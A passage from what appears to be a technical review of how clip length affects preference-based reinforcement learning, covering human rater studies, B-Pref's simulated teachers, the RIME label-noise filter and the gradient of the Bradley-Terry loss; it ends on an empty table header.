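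The raters clearly preferred clips that began later in the task. Since every clip came from an expert agent, this preference probably reflects progress more than skill. An arm pulling the window open looks closer to success than one still reaching for the handle, even if both are moving perfectly. Twenty answers are enough to detect a preference this strong but too few to measure it well. If the raters had chosen at random, they would have favoured the later clip in 16 or more of the 20 answers only 0.6% of the time.

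Luan and colleagues argue that comparisons across stages are ambiguous and tiring for raters. They cite event segmentation theory from cognitive science, which holds that people divide what they watch into discrete events. Their own test results fit that account rather loosely. If raters had found such pairs ambiguous, they should have split their answers or often chosen "indistinguishable", but their answers showed a clear pattern. The paper's text doesn't report how often raters chose "indistinguishable", so they may well have been unable to tell some pairs apart.

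My reading of... 

<!-- Editor: the three-word fragment directly above this comment is a drafting slip; please delete it. -->

When two clips show different stages of a task, the limited use of a correct answer may be a bigger problem than rater error. A correct answer trains the reward model to score pulling above reaching, but not to distinguish good reaching from bad. Luan and colleagues show that if the preference for later stages is strong enough to decide every comparison across stages, those comparisons don't help rank actions within a stage. With *n* equally common stages, only about one in *n* random pairs shows two clips from the same stage.

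Longer clips should make it rarer for a pair to show entirely different parts of a task. If a task takes 100 steps and clips start at random points but fit inside it, about 44% of pairs of 20-step clips share some part of the task, and all pairs of 50-step clips do. But longer clips also contain more stages, so a rater may have to weigh a better reach in one clip against a better pull in the other. STAIR's measure of stage difference accounts for both problems by favouring pairs whose clips start and end at similar points and clips that span little of the task.

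In another test, Luan and colleagues judged whether the two 50-step clips in a pair showed the same stage, giving 50 labels per task. They shuffled the pairs to hide which algorithm had chosen each one. They judged more of STAIR's pairs than PEBBLE's to be from the same stage. STAIR's selection method therefore works as intended, but the test can't show whether matching the stages makes raters more accurate, because nobody had to say which clip was better.

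### Fifty answers for every pair

Researchers who rate their own clips know the tasks unusually well. Metcalf and colleagues instead collected answers from 2,033 people in 46 countries through a crowdsourcing platform. They trained Walker to stand, walk and run, and compared agents that learned from the crowd's labels, an oracle's labels and the true reward.

Rounds of feedback took place every 20,000 steps, from step 10,000 to step 190,000. In each round of the crowd condition:

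1. The system selected 200 pairs by ensemble disagreement.
2. Fifty people answered each pair, choosing one clip, "equal" or "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label.
3. The researchers discarded pairs with a "cannot tell" majority and trained the reward model on 100 of the rest.

Each agent then continued training until step 500,000 without new labels. Over ten rounds, the crowd gave about 100 answers for every label a reward model used.

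Metcalf and colleagues don't state their clip length. It was probably 50 steps, because they took their settings from earlier work with PEBBLE, for which both Lee and colleagues and Mu and colleagues use 50 steps on DeepMind Control.

A majority vote of 50 people is much more reliable than one person's judgment if people err independently. With 51 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 76% of the time. Voting can't remove errors that people share, though. Where the crowd's label differs from the oracle's, the clips were probably very close or the crowd was judging by something other than the known reward.

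No round lost more than 27 of its 200 pairs (13.5%) to "cannot tell" answers. The most were lost in the first round, when the agents had only explored and had not yet learned any task. Raters in the *CLARIFY* comparison skipped 37% to 47% of pairs. The two rates measure different things, because in that comparison one rater's doubt was enough to lose a pair and skipping was the only alternative to choosing a clip.

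The crowd's raters agreed little in the first round and moderately in the last. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Across the three tasks, κ rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. If raters had used only two answers, equally often, two randomly chosen raters would have agreed about 55% of the time in the first round and 72.5% in the last.

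Agreement with the oracle followed a different course. In the first round the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. In the second round the match dropped sharply for standing and running, and less for walking. Over training as a whole it was highest for walking and lowest for standing. It fell again for walking in the last two rounds, while it rose slightly for the other two tasks. (Metcalf and colleagues chart these later rounds without giving figures.)

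A match requires the crowd and the oracle to give the same answer. In the first round, the crowd sometimes returned a tie but the oracle never did, so every tie from the crowd would lower these match rates, just as an error would. When the crowd did choose a clip, its accuracy was presumably higher than the 58% to 75% match rates.

### Why the crowd did better early and worse late

The first round allows the cleanest comparison, because the crowd and the oracle labelled the same pairs. Metcalf and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of labels, then trained an agent for 20,000 steps. They also trained separately on the 100 pairs raters agreed on most and the 100 they agreed on least. Each score is the agent's return as a share of the return that an agent trained on the true reward achieved at the same stage.

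| Task | Oracle | Crowd, random pairs | Crowd, highest agreement | Crowd, lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

The crowd's labels led to better results than the oracle's on all three tasks, though the scores near 1 for running may mean little. An agent that learns from the true reward takes longer to learn to run than to stand, so its running may have been easy to match after so few steps.

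Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's advantage to its use of ties. Early clips mostly show a robot flailing, and the oracle picks a winner however small the difference. Suppose two such clips have partial returns of 1.02 and 1.00. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the true rewards give the better clip a 50.5% probability of being preferred. An oracle label pushes the reward model towards 100%, while a tie pushes it towards 50%, which is almost exactly right. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by letting the oracle return ties on the same pairs.

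The early advantage was also short-lived. Averaged over all the training up to step 190,000, the crowd and the oracle did about equally well, and the oracle pulled ahead only afterwards:

| Task | Crowd, before 190,000 | Oracle, before 190,000 | Crowd, after 190,000 | Oracle, after 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

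Metcalf and colleagues found that raters agreed more in the late rounds, and they remark that the task seems to get easier. This conflicts with their suggestion that late clips are harder to judge because they all resemble the target behaviour. If that suggestion is right, longer clips should help late in training, provided that the remaining differences are steady enough to add up.

The standing task fits their explanation poorly. By the eighth round, raters agreed strongly on most standing pairs, yet over training their labels matched the oracle's least on this task, and the crowd-trained agent fell furthest behind on it. Raters who couldn't see a difference wouldn't agree so well. It seems more likely that they shared an idea of good standing that differed from what the reward function rewarded, and longer clips wouldn't obviously change that.

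The gap may have another explanation. It opened when the labels stopped, and the agents then trained for 310,000 more steps on a fixed reward model. Small errors in that model could matter more as the agents reached behaviour that no clip had shown. Metcalf and colleagues also say that the crowd's reward models generalised less well to new behaviour. An experiment that continued the feedback past step 190,000 would help show whether the gap came from poor late labels or from ending the labelling too soon.

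The clip length on which raters agree most may not be the best one for training. For standing and walking, training on the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than training on random pairs. Perhaps people agree most on obvious pairs, from which the reward model has little left to learn. Agreement may still be the only measure available in real applications because, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decomposition and Foresight*, an unsolved real-world problem has no simulated teacher to check against.

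### Measuring accuracy at different lengths

Accuracy is hard to compare across clip lengths because the oracle's answer can change with the length. Suppose that robot A walks faster than robot B but falls at step 40. The oracle ranks A higher on 25-step clips but may rank B higher on 60-step clips. A rater who gives the same two answers is right both times, but only the longer clips require weighing A's speed against its fall. If accuracy were lower on the longer clips, the cause could be the rater's memory or the harder comparison.

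A fair test would therefore use the same raters and tasks at each length, report accuracy separately for pairs with similar reward differences, and count wrong answers, ties and "cannot tell" separately. It would also need many more answers than the tests on close pairs used. Researchers would need about 1,100 answers at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. At 4 seconds an answer, that would take a little over an hour per length, and more for long clips.

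Such a test could also look for recency, a tendency to give more weight to what one saw last, by using pairs of equal partial return in which one clip has its best moments at the start and the other at the end. Raters without recency should choose each about equally often. None of the four sets of human tests measures recency, because none records which part of a clip decided the answer. Luan and colleagues found a preference for clips from late in the task, which is different from giving more weight to the last moments within a clip.

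If raters judge mainly by the end of a clip, longer clips would provide less information than their step count suggests. A rater who considers only the last 20 steps uses 80% of a 25-step clip but only 20% of a 100-step one. The standard reward model would still spread the label evenly over all 100 steps, including the 80 that didn't affect the answer.

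## How simulated teachers model mistakes, indifference and myopia

B-Pref, designed by Lee and colleagues, uses a simulated teacher that can depart from the oracle in five ways: it can skip a query, call a tie, choose partly at random, give more weight to the end of a clip, or give the wrong answer by accident. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes B-Pref as the first benchmark for comparing preference-based algorithms consistently without expensive human feedback. Later work on noisy labels often starts from its teachers.

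Clip length affects simulated teachers' mistakes, indifference and myopia differently, so the results of an experiment that varied clip length could favour long or short clips depending on which teacher answered the queries.

### The rules in order

For each query, the program adds up the true rewards in both segments and then works through four steps:

1. If neither partial return reaches a skip threshold, δ_skip, it discards the query.
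2. If the two partial returns differ by less than an equal threshold, δ_equal, it returns an indifferent label.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, with probabilities from the formula below.
4. With probability ε, it reverses that preference.

The formula in step 3 is a Bradley-Terry model with two extra constants:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{L-t} r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{L-t} r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{L-t} r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\right)}$$

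The rationality constant β controls how random the choice is. At β = 0 the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as β approaches infinity it always picks the clip with the higher sum. The discount factor γ controls myopia. The last timestep in a clip has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, so at γ = 1 all timesteps count equally. Steps 1 and 2 of the procedure always use unweighted sums.

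Lee and colleagues test six teachers, five of which change one setting of the oracle:

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | Skipping and ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | ∞ | 1 | 0 | none |
| Stoc (stochastic) | **1** | 1 | 0 | none |
| Mistake | ∞ | 1 | **0.1** | none |
| Skip | ∞ | 1 | 0 | **skips at 0.1** |
| Equal | ∞ | 1 | 0 | **ties at 0.1** |
| Myopic | ∞ | **0.9** | 0 | none |

(The paper's appendix gives the Mistake teacher ε = 0, which would make it an oracle. This must be a misprint, because the main text has 0.1 and so do the settings that Lee and colleagues published with their code.)

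### Mistakes and noisy choices

The Mistake teacher gets 10% of its answers wrong, regardless of clip length or the pair being compared. It is as likely to misjudge a pair in which one robot walks well and the other lies on the floor as a pair in which both walk at almost the same speed. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which implies only half as many errors because half of the random answers would be right.

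The Stoc teacher makes most of its errors on close pairs, which is more like what people do, but it also gets more accurate as clips get longer, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies. If the better clip has a steady advantage of 0.05 per step, the teacher picks it 62% of the time at 10 steps, 78% at 25, 92% at 50 and over 99% at 100. This teacher therefore can't be used to test whether longer clips make raters more accurate, because its formula already assumes that they do.

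A simulated teacher with β = 1 and γ = 1 chooses by exactly the formula used in the reward model, so training only has to estimate the rewards from noisy answers. A human rater who judges clips by average speed would not follow that formula.

The Stoc teacher's error rate also depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward in a task would affect the teacher's choices in the same way as raising β from 1 to 2, or as doubling the clip length when the advantage is steady. Lee and colleagues adjust the thresholds for skipping and ties to each task's reward scale, but they leave β at 1. The same teacher may therefore be close to an oracle on one task and very noisy on another.

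### Thresholds that grow with the clip

The thresholds do scale with clip length. Write *T* for the number of steps in an episode and *R* for the average return of the agent's current policy. The Skip and Equal teachers both use

$$\delta = \frac{L}{T} \times R \times 0.1$$

or a tenth of what the agent currently earns, on average, in *L* steps. If an agent earns 500 in a 1,000-step episode, δ is 0.5 for 10-step clips and 2.5 for 50-step clips. In both cases this works out at 0.05 per step.

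The Equal teacher therefore compares *average* rewards. With this agent, at every clip length, it calls a tie if one behaviour is better by a steady 0.04 per step and picks the better clip if the advantage is 0.06. It is more like the rater who judges average speed than one who adds up small advantages. With a fixed threshold of 2.5, by contrast, a steady advantage of 0.1 per step would be a tie on clips shorter than 25 steps and a clear preference on longer ones.

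Ties become more common on longer clips if the clip with the higher reward keeps changing from step to step, because the differences average out. If the reward difference at each step is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the chance of a tie is 25% at 10 steps and 52% at 50. Real differences usually last longer than a step, since a robot that has fallen stays down for a while. If a tenth of the variance comes from a constant difference between the two clips, the chance of a tie rises only from 18% at 10 steps to 23% at 50.

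Both thresholds also rise as the agent improves. Early in training, when an average 50-step clip might earn 1, the Equal teacher would rate clips that earn 1.02 and 1.00 as equal, because their difference is below 0.1. Metcalf and colleagues thought their crowd was doing something similar when its early labels proved more useful than the oracle's. Later, when an average clip earns 45, two clips must differ by at least 4.5 to avoid a tie.

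The Skip teacher discards a pair only when both clips have a total reward below a tenth of the agent's average for that many steps, regardless of how much better one is than the other. Lee and colleagues describe it at one point as skipping queries "with similar behaviors", but the rule they give doesn't consider similarity. The raters in the CLARIFY tests skipped pairs more often when the clips were close, so this teacher is a poor model of them.

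### Myopia over short and long clips

The Myopic teacher always picks the clip with the higher weighted sum. At γ = 0.9 the weights fall by half about every 6.6 steps, and the share of the total weight on the last *k* steps is

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^L}$$

In a 50-step clip, the last 10 steps carry 65% of the weight and the first 25 together carry about 7%. A longer clip hardly changes the teacher's answer, because the steps added at the start have almost no weight.

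How often this teacher contradicts the oracle depends on how the rewards vary within a clip. Take the simplest case, in which the reward difference at each step is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The ordinary sum and the weighted sum are then both normal, with correlation

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t w_t}{\sqrt{L \sum_t w_t^2}}, \qquad w_t = 0.9^{L-t}$$

and they have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. For 10 steps ρ is 0.958, so the two teachers disagree on 9% of pairs. For 50 steps ρ is 0.613 and they disagree on 29%.

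The Myopic teacher and the oracle disagree less often when the difference between the clips persists across steps. If the same robot is better at every step, they agree at any clip length. If a constant difference between the clips accounts for a tenth of the variance, as in the second example of ties, the teacher and the oracle disagree on 6% of 10-step pairs and 15% of 50-step pairs.

The table shows these calculations. The rows for Equal assume a threshold of 0.05 per step and a standard deviation of 0.5. "Partly constant" means that a tenth of the variance comes from a constant difference.

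| Teacher and assumption | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: wrong answers | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Stoc: wrong answers, steady advantage of 0.05 | 38% | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| Equal: ties, independent differences | 25% | 38% | 52% | 68% |
| Equal: ties, partly constant differences | 18% | 21% | 23% | 24% |
| Myopic: disagrees with oracle, independent differences | 9% | 20% | 29% | 36% |
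| Myopic: disagrees with oracle, partly constant differences | 6% | 11% | 15% | 17% |

A discount of 0.9 per step is probably too strong for a person. The 50-step clips that Mu and colleagues watched lasted 1.5 seconds, so the last 10 steps took 0.3 seconds. A rater who behaved like the Myopic teacher would base about two thirds of the judgement on those 0.3 seconds. Lee and colleagues motivate the rule by noting that people may remember the end of a clip best, but they don't derive the discount from measurements of raters.

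An experimenter who varies clip length must also decide whether the teacher's myopia should span a fixed number of steps or a fixed proportion of the clip. If γ stays at 0.9, the teacher always attends to roughly the same number of final steps. Giving a 10-step clip the same proportions as a 50-step clip at γ = 0.9 requires lowering γ to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Disagreement with the oracle grows with clip length when γ is fixed, but is much more stable when γ is scaled to the clip.

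A teacher that is both noisy and myopic can lose almost all the improvement that the Stoc teacher gets from longer clips. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and the same steady advantage of 0.05, the weights never add up to more than 10, so the weighted advantage never exceeds 0.5. The teacher picks the better clip 58% of the time at 10 steps, 61% at 25 and 62% at both 50 and 100. Lee and colleagues say that their program makes such combinations straightforward, but they change one setting at a time in their own experiments to isolate its effect.

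### Results on the benchmark

Lee and colleagues trained agents with all six teachers on four tasks, two from DeepMind Control (walking with Walker and with the four-legged Quadruped) and two from Meta-world (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole). They compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, their version of the 2017 method that uses a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained each combination ten times and reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs.

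PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most cases, especially on the robot arm. Both algorithms often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, the two that choose the wrong clip at random. On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the oracle. Lee and colleagues plot the results for the Myopic teacher but don't give numbers or discuss them.

These experiments did not test the effect of clip length. Segment length differed only between the two suites, and the two segments in a query always had the same length. A difference in results between Walker and the robot arm could come from segment length, but the tasks also differ in their rewards, episode lengths and number of queries.

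The success of the Equal teacher suggests that forcing a choice between similar clips can do harm. A separate test on Quadruped, with the Equal teacher and 2,000 queries, also supports allowing ties. Lee and colleagues compared several methods of selecting queries and found that those choosing pairs on which the reward model was uncertain produced more ties but led to higher returns. They think the uncertain pairs were more informative. More ties therefore needn't mean more wasted queries, even if longer clips or choosing closer pairs made ties common.

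They also tried to protect the reward model from the Mistake teacher with the allowance for error from 2017. It helped only marginally on Walker with 500 queries, even though this teacher's errors are close to the kind the allowance describes. About 50 of the 500 labels are wrong, and a neural network can learn some of those individually. With unlimited labels, a constant 10% flip rate would only make the model less confident, since nine of every ten labels on any given kind of pair would still be right.

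### How much each kind of error costs

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the Myopic teacher. The paper compares RIME, an algorithm that tries to detect wrong labels during training, with PEBBLE and other algorithms under several of the B-Pref teachers, and also varies the Mistake teacher's flip rate. The table shows PEBBLE's results, averaged over five runs, with 50-step segments on every task.

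| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 | 230 |
| Quadruped (return) | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 | 125 |
| Button Press (% success) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 93 | 18 |
| Hammer (% success) | 37 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 37 | 16 |

The runs with flipped labels used 500 labels for Walker, 2,000 for Quadruped, 10,000 for Button Press and 20,000 for Hammer. Those were also the standard amounts for low error rates, so the results in the first four columns probably come from runs with the same amounts.

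Myopia reduced returns far less than random flips did. The only sizeable drop was 115 on Walker, which is about 1.5 times its standard error and could be due to chance. With the Myopic teacher, the return of another algorithm, MRN, fell by 157 on Quadruped, again with large variation between runs. RIME's returns on both walking tasks changed by at most 10.

If rewards were independent from step to step, a Myopic teacher would contradict the oracle on 29% of 50-step pairs, almost the same rate as in the last column. Yet the results in the two columns differ greatly, for two likely reasons. First, rewards in walking tasks persist from one step to the next, so the Myopic teacher probably contradicted the oracle on fewer than 29% of pairs. Second, when it did contradict the oracle, the clips were more likely to have similar partial returns, and a wrong answer about a near-tie distorts the reward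 model less, whereas the Mistake teacher is as likely to reverse an obvious pair as a close one.

Two teachers with the same rater accuracy can produce very different agents. If longer clips raised human accuracy from 75% to 80%, the benefit would depend on which errors disappeared.

The figures for PEBBLE and RIME also support the earlier finding about ties and skipping on Quadruped, but MRN did slightly worse with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the oracle. All of these differences are uncertain because there were only five runs and the standard deviations sometimes exceed 200.

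### Detecting wrong labels

RIME compares each label with the reward model's own prediction. For a label that prefers one clip, its measure of disagreement is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that answer. It then sorts the labels into three groups:

- If the measure is below a lower threshold, RIME trains on the label as it stands.
- If the measure is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. This happens when the model gave the answer a probability below 1 in 1,000.
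- RIME ignores labels between the two thresholds.

The lower threshold starts loose and tightens during training. RIME also pretrains the reward model, before any labels arrive, to predict the exploration reward that PEBBLE uses at that stage.

Cheng and colleagues report that on Walker, with 1,000 labels, 30% of them flipped, RIME reached a return of 741 and PEBBLE 431. On Button Press, with 20,000 labels and the same error rate, RIME succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 22%.

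RIME's upper threshold requires a larger reward gap per step on shorter clips, because the model's prediction depends on the difference between summed rewards. For RIME to reverse a label on a 50-step pair, the model must score the rejected clip higher by an average of 0.14 per step. On a 10-step pair, the average must be 0.69. Cheng and colleagues tuned the threshold with 50-step segments, so anyone using RIME to compare clip lengths would have to retune it or risk confusing the effect of length with that of the filter.

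RIME was also tested with human teachers. Five students who had no background in robotics and knew only the objective taught Hopper to do backflips, with 100 labels for each algorithm. Their labels disagreed with a hand-written reward function on nearly 40% of pairs, yet Hopper learned consecutive backflips with RIME, which clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

In simulation, random flips at that rate were much harder to overcome. RIME failed on Cheetah at 40% and on Walker at 45%, even with ten times as many labels. Hopper is a different task, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the students' disagreements weren't like random flips. Some were probably errors on close pairs, and some may have reflected a different idea of a good backflip. Cheng and colleagues say that the difference between human errors and those of the B-Pref teachers needs more study.

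### Errors that depend on the clips

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let the chance of an error depend on what the clips contain. Among their teachers are ones that err on pairs with:

- similar states and actions, measured either directly or after a neural network has compressed each segment;
- different magnitudes of some feature, such as the torques on a robot's joints;
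- similar returns according to the current reward model, which means that the model is unsure which clip is better.

They also combine these rules. For each one, they compare its errors at rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% with random flips at the same rate, mostly using RIME and averaging over five runs.

Errors on similar clips did less damage than random errors in one test and more in another, so they can't be assumed to be harmless. On Walker with a 40% error rate, Li and colleagues found a return of 360 when the errors fell on pairs with similar states and actions, and 120 when labels were flipped at random. On Cheetah with a 30% error rate, the returns were 381 and 473. Errors on pairs that the reward model was unsure about lowered the Cheetah return much further, to 182.

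RIME's filtering rule helps explain this. When the model gives both answers a probability of one half, its measured disagreement with the label is 0.69. RIME keeps labels whose disagreement is below a lower threshold, which settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press in Cheng and colleagues' runs, so it would have kept such a label whether it was right or wrong. Random flips also affect pairs on which the model is confident, where the filter can catch them.

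On the three DeepMind Control tasks, the structured errors led to lower returns than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons at a 10% error rate, but in only 11 of 24 at 20%. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so these counts are better evidence that the kind of error matters than that one kind is always worse.

RIME also lost much of its advantage over algorithms without error detection. It failed to come first among four algorithms in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. A method that looks robust with the Mistake teacher may simply be good at detecting that teacher's unusual errors.

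In another test, Li and colleagues replaced the scripted teacher with vision-language models, AI systems that take both images and text. The models compared single images from Cart Pole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The smallest model was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on similar images. The agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. The larger models made far fewer errors, but their agents did worse than agents trained with random flips at the same rates. Each result comes from a single run.

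(Li and colleagues leave out indifferent labels on the grounds that they make no difference to training. That is hard to reconcile with the loss function or with the good results of the Equal teacher on Quadruped.)

### Clip length as a cause of error

Under some of the rules in the 2026 paper, the error rate would depend on clip length if Li and colleagues hadn't fixed it. One example sets the chance of an error to 1 divided by the squared distance between the two segments, up to a maximum of 1. If the squared distance grows by 0.2 per step, the teacher is wrong 50% of the time at 10 steps and 10% of the time at 50. In the experiments, Li and colleagues choose a cutoff that produces the desired share of errors, so changing the clip length would only change which pairs the teacher gets wrong.

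They don't vary the segment length either. They don't state it directly, but the network that compresses Cheetah segments has 1,150 inputs, which matches 50 steps with 23 state and action values each.

None of the teachers in these three papers gets tired, loses track or misses an event *because* a clip is long. The Myopic teacher comes closest, since its disagreement with the oracle usually grows with length, but it always remembers the end perfectly. A teacher that could lose track would be easy to write. Suppose that at every step it has a 0.5% chance of losing track and that it then guesses, while otherwise it chooses like the Stoc teacher. With a steady advantage of 0.05 per step, its accuracy would be:

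| Clip length | Stoc teacher | Stoc teacher that can lose track |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 62% | 62% |
| 50 steps | 92% | 83% |
| 100 steps | 99% | 80% |
| 200 steps | over 99.9% | 68% |

Accuracy now peaks at around 60 steps and then falls. The 0.5% rate is invented, and a higher rate would move the peak towards shorter clips. Choosing a realistic rate would require human answers at several clip lengths. It would be better to express the rate per second, so that it doesn't change with the speed of the video.

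## What longer clips give the reward model when labels are perfect

When an oracle answers the queries, clip length doesn't affect label accuracy, because the oracle adds up a clip's rewards correctly however long the clip is. Length affects only what the reward model can learn from each label. A label on a longer clip covers more states but carries less information about which step made the difference.

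### The same push on every step

Both effects follow from the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss. Write Δ for the difference between the two segments' predicted partial returns:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{L} \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)$$

The predicted probability that the rater prefers segment 1 is *P* = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), whose derivative is *P*(1 − *P*). For a single label, the loss is −μ(1) log *P* − μ(2) log(1 − *P*), so its slope with respect to Δ is

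$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\Delta} = -\mu(1)(1-P) + \mu(2)P = P - \mu(1)$$

because μ(1) and μ(2) add up to 1. Every predicted reward in segment 1 enters Δ once with a plus sign, and every one in segment 2 once with a minus sign. Therefore, for every step *t*,

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)} = P - \mu(1), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)} = -(P - \mu(1))$$

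The right-hand sides don't depend on *t*, which is why every step in a clip gets the same push.

A neural network doesn't store a separate reward for each step, so the push acts on its parameters θ:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss} = (P - \mu(1)) \left( \sum_{t=1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t) \right)$$

States that appear in both clips cancel out. If both robots spend their first ten steps getting up the same way, those steps hardly affect training.

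*Preference Transformer* (2023) lets the push differ between steps. Its preference model uses a weighted sum of rewards, and the reward at each step can depend on all earlier steps in the clip. Each step's weight multiplies the push on that step, so training can concentrate on a few critical events, although the network still has to learn the weights from the same labels.

The table shows both effects in an invented example. One clip contains a single good step that earns 1 more than the matching step in the other clip. The reward differences at all other steps are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The last column shows the size of the push that remains on each step for a different pair, where the model already predicts the right answer by giving the better clip 0.1 more reward at every step.

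| Clip length | Steps covered by one label | Oracle prefers the clip with the good step | Remaining push per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 0.475 |
| 10 | 20 | 75% | 0.269 |
| 25 | 50 | 66% | 0.076 |
| 50 | 100 | 61% | 0.007 |
| 100 | 200 | 58% | under 0.001 |

In 50-step clips, the oracle prefers the clip without the good step 39% of the time. These labels are correct because the preferred clip has the higher total reward, but they lower the predicted reward for the good step.

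The last column shows that clip length also affects the scale of the learned reward. Small differences over 50 steps add up to a confident prediction, so a label on two 50-step clips almost stops pushing their rewards apart long before a label on two single steps does. A reward model trained on long clips may therefore learn smaller differences per step, even if it ranks behaviours the same way.

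*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a related drawback of longer segments in a setting where the agent gets feedback on each segment of an episode separately, rather than on a comparison between two clips. When the feedback is binary, the drawback comes from the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a reward sum into a probability. The curve flattens at its ends, so the answers carry less information about differences between large sums. In a small simulated task with 24-step episodes, dividing the episode into equal segments worked best, and performance generally got worse as the division became more uneven, especially when it included a very long segment. When the feedback was the sum itself, the number of equal segments made little difference.

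### When the gain and the loss cancel

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of a few features of each step, such as speed and height, and the reward model only has to learn the weights, *w*. If *X* is the first clip's feature totals minus the second's, the oracle prefers the first clip whenever *w* · *X* is positive.

If the features at each step are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the distribution of *X* for clips of *L* steps is the single-step distribution scaled up by √*L*. Multiplying *X* by a positive number can't change the sign of *w* · *X*. A set of 500 labels on 50-step clips therefore contains exactly as much information about the relative weights as 500 labels on single steps, even though it covers 50 times as many steps.

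Real feature values persist for more than one step. Suppose a tenth of each feature's variance comes from a component that stays constant throughout the clip. Steady differences add up over a clip while brief ones partly cancel, so the constant component accounts for 53% of the variance of *X* at 10 steps and 85% at 50. If all features persist equally, this only rescales *X* again and clip length still doesn't matter, but it does matter if some features persist more than others. For example, a robot's average speed may differ between two clips from start to finish, while the position of its feet changes with every stride. Labels then depend on both features when clips are a single step, but mostly on speed when clips are long.

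Longer clips should therefore teach the reward model more about steady features and less about brief ones. This often suits how researchers score agents, because the return of a 1,000-step episode is also a long sum in which brief differences mostly cancel. It would suit tasks less well when success depends on one short action, such as releasing an object at the right moment.

Longer clips also help when rewards are rare. If a reward of 1 arrives at each step with probability 0.02, two single steps have different rewards only 4% of the time, so almost all labels are ties. The partial returns differ in 30% of pairs of 10-step clips and 69% of pairs of 50-step clips. A tie still gives the model some information, but the model can't learn what earns a reward from ties between unrewarded steps, even hundreds of them.

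### Experiments with the same number of labels

The earliest experiments mostly compared clips with single steps, and clips gave better results. Christiano and colleagues ran one such test, using single frames, in 2017. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) repeated the comparison on the four-legged Quadruped's walking task, using a scripted teacher that chose between segments according to the true reward. Over ten runs, agents learned better from longer segments than from single steps ("step-wise feedback").

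Lee and colleagues believe that longer segments helped because they provide more context. But the scripted teacher had access to the true reward, so it could judge a step without context. PEBBLE's reward model scores each state-action pair separately, so it can't use the neighbouring steps either. A more likely reason is that single steps of a walking robot differ largely in where its legs are in the stride, which has little to do with how well it walks. Brief features would then be obscuring steady ones, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

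In 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested seven segment lengths between 1 and 20 steps. Longer segments clearly helped when the labels came from partial returns without noise, but they helped less or not at all under some other conditions.

Two papers from 2026 compare longer clips with each other. *LEMUR* (2026) trains agents on tasks with several objectives, using preferences from teachers who weigh the objectives differently. With 300 queries per teacher, it tested segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps. Agents still performed well with shorter segments, but they did better with longer ones. Choosing pairs on which the reward model was uncertain, rather than choosing them at random, also improved performance consistently, but by less than using longer segments did.

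*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The researchers expected 200-step segments to work better than 25-step ones, but both lengths worked about equally well in most cases on Walker tasks. They suggest that walking is so repetitive that a short segment shows what matters. This resembles the example in which all features persist equally and clip length makes no difference.

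| Work | Task | Steps per segment | Labels | Teacher | Runs | Result with longer segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
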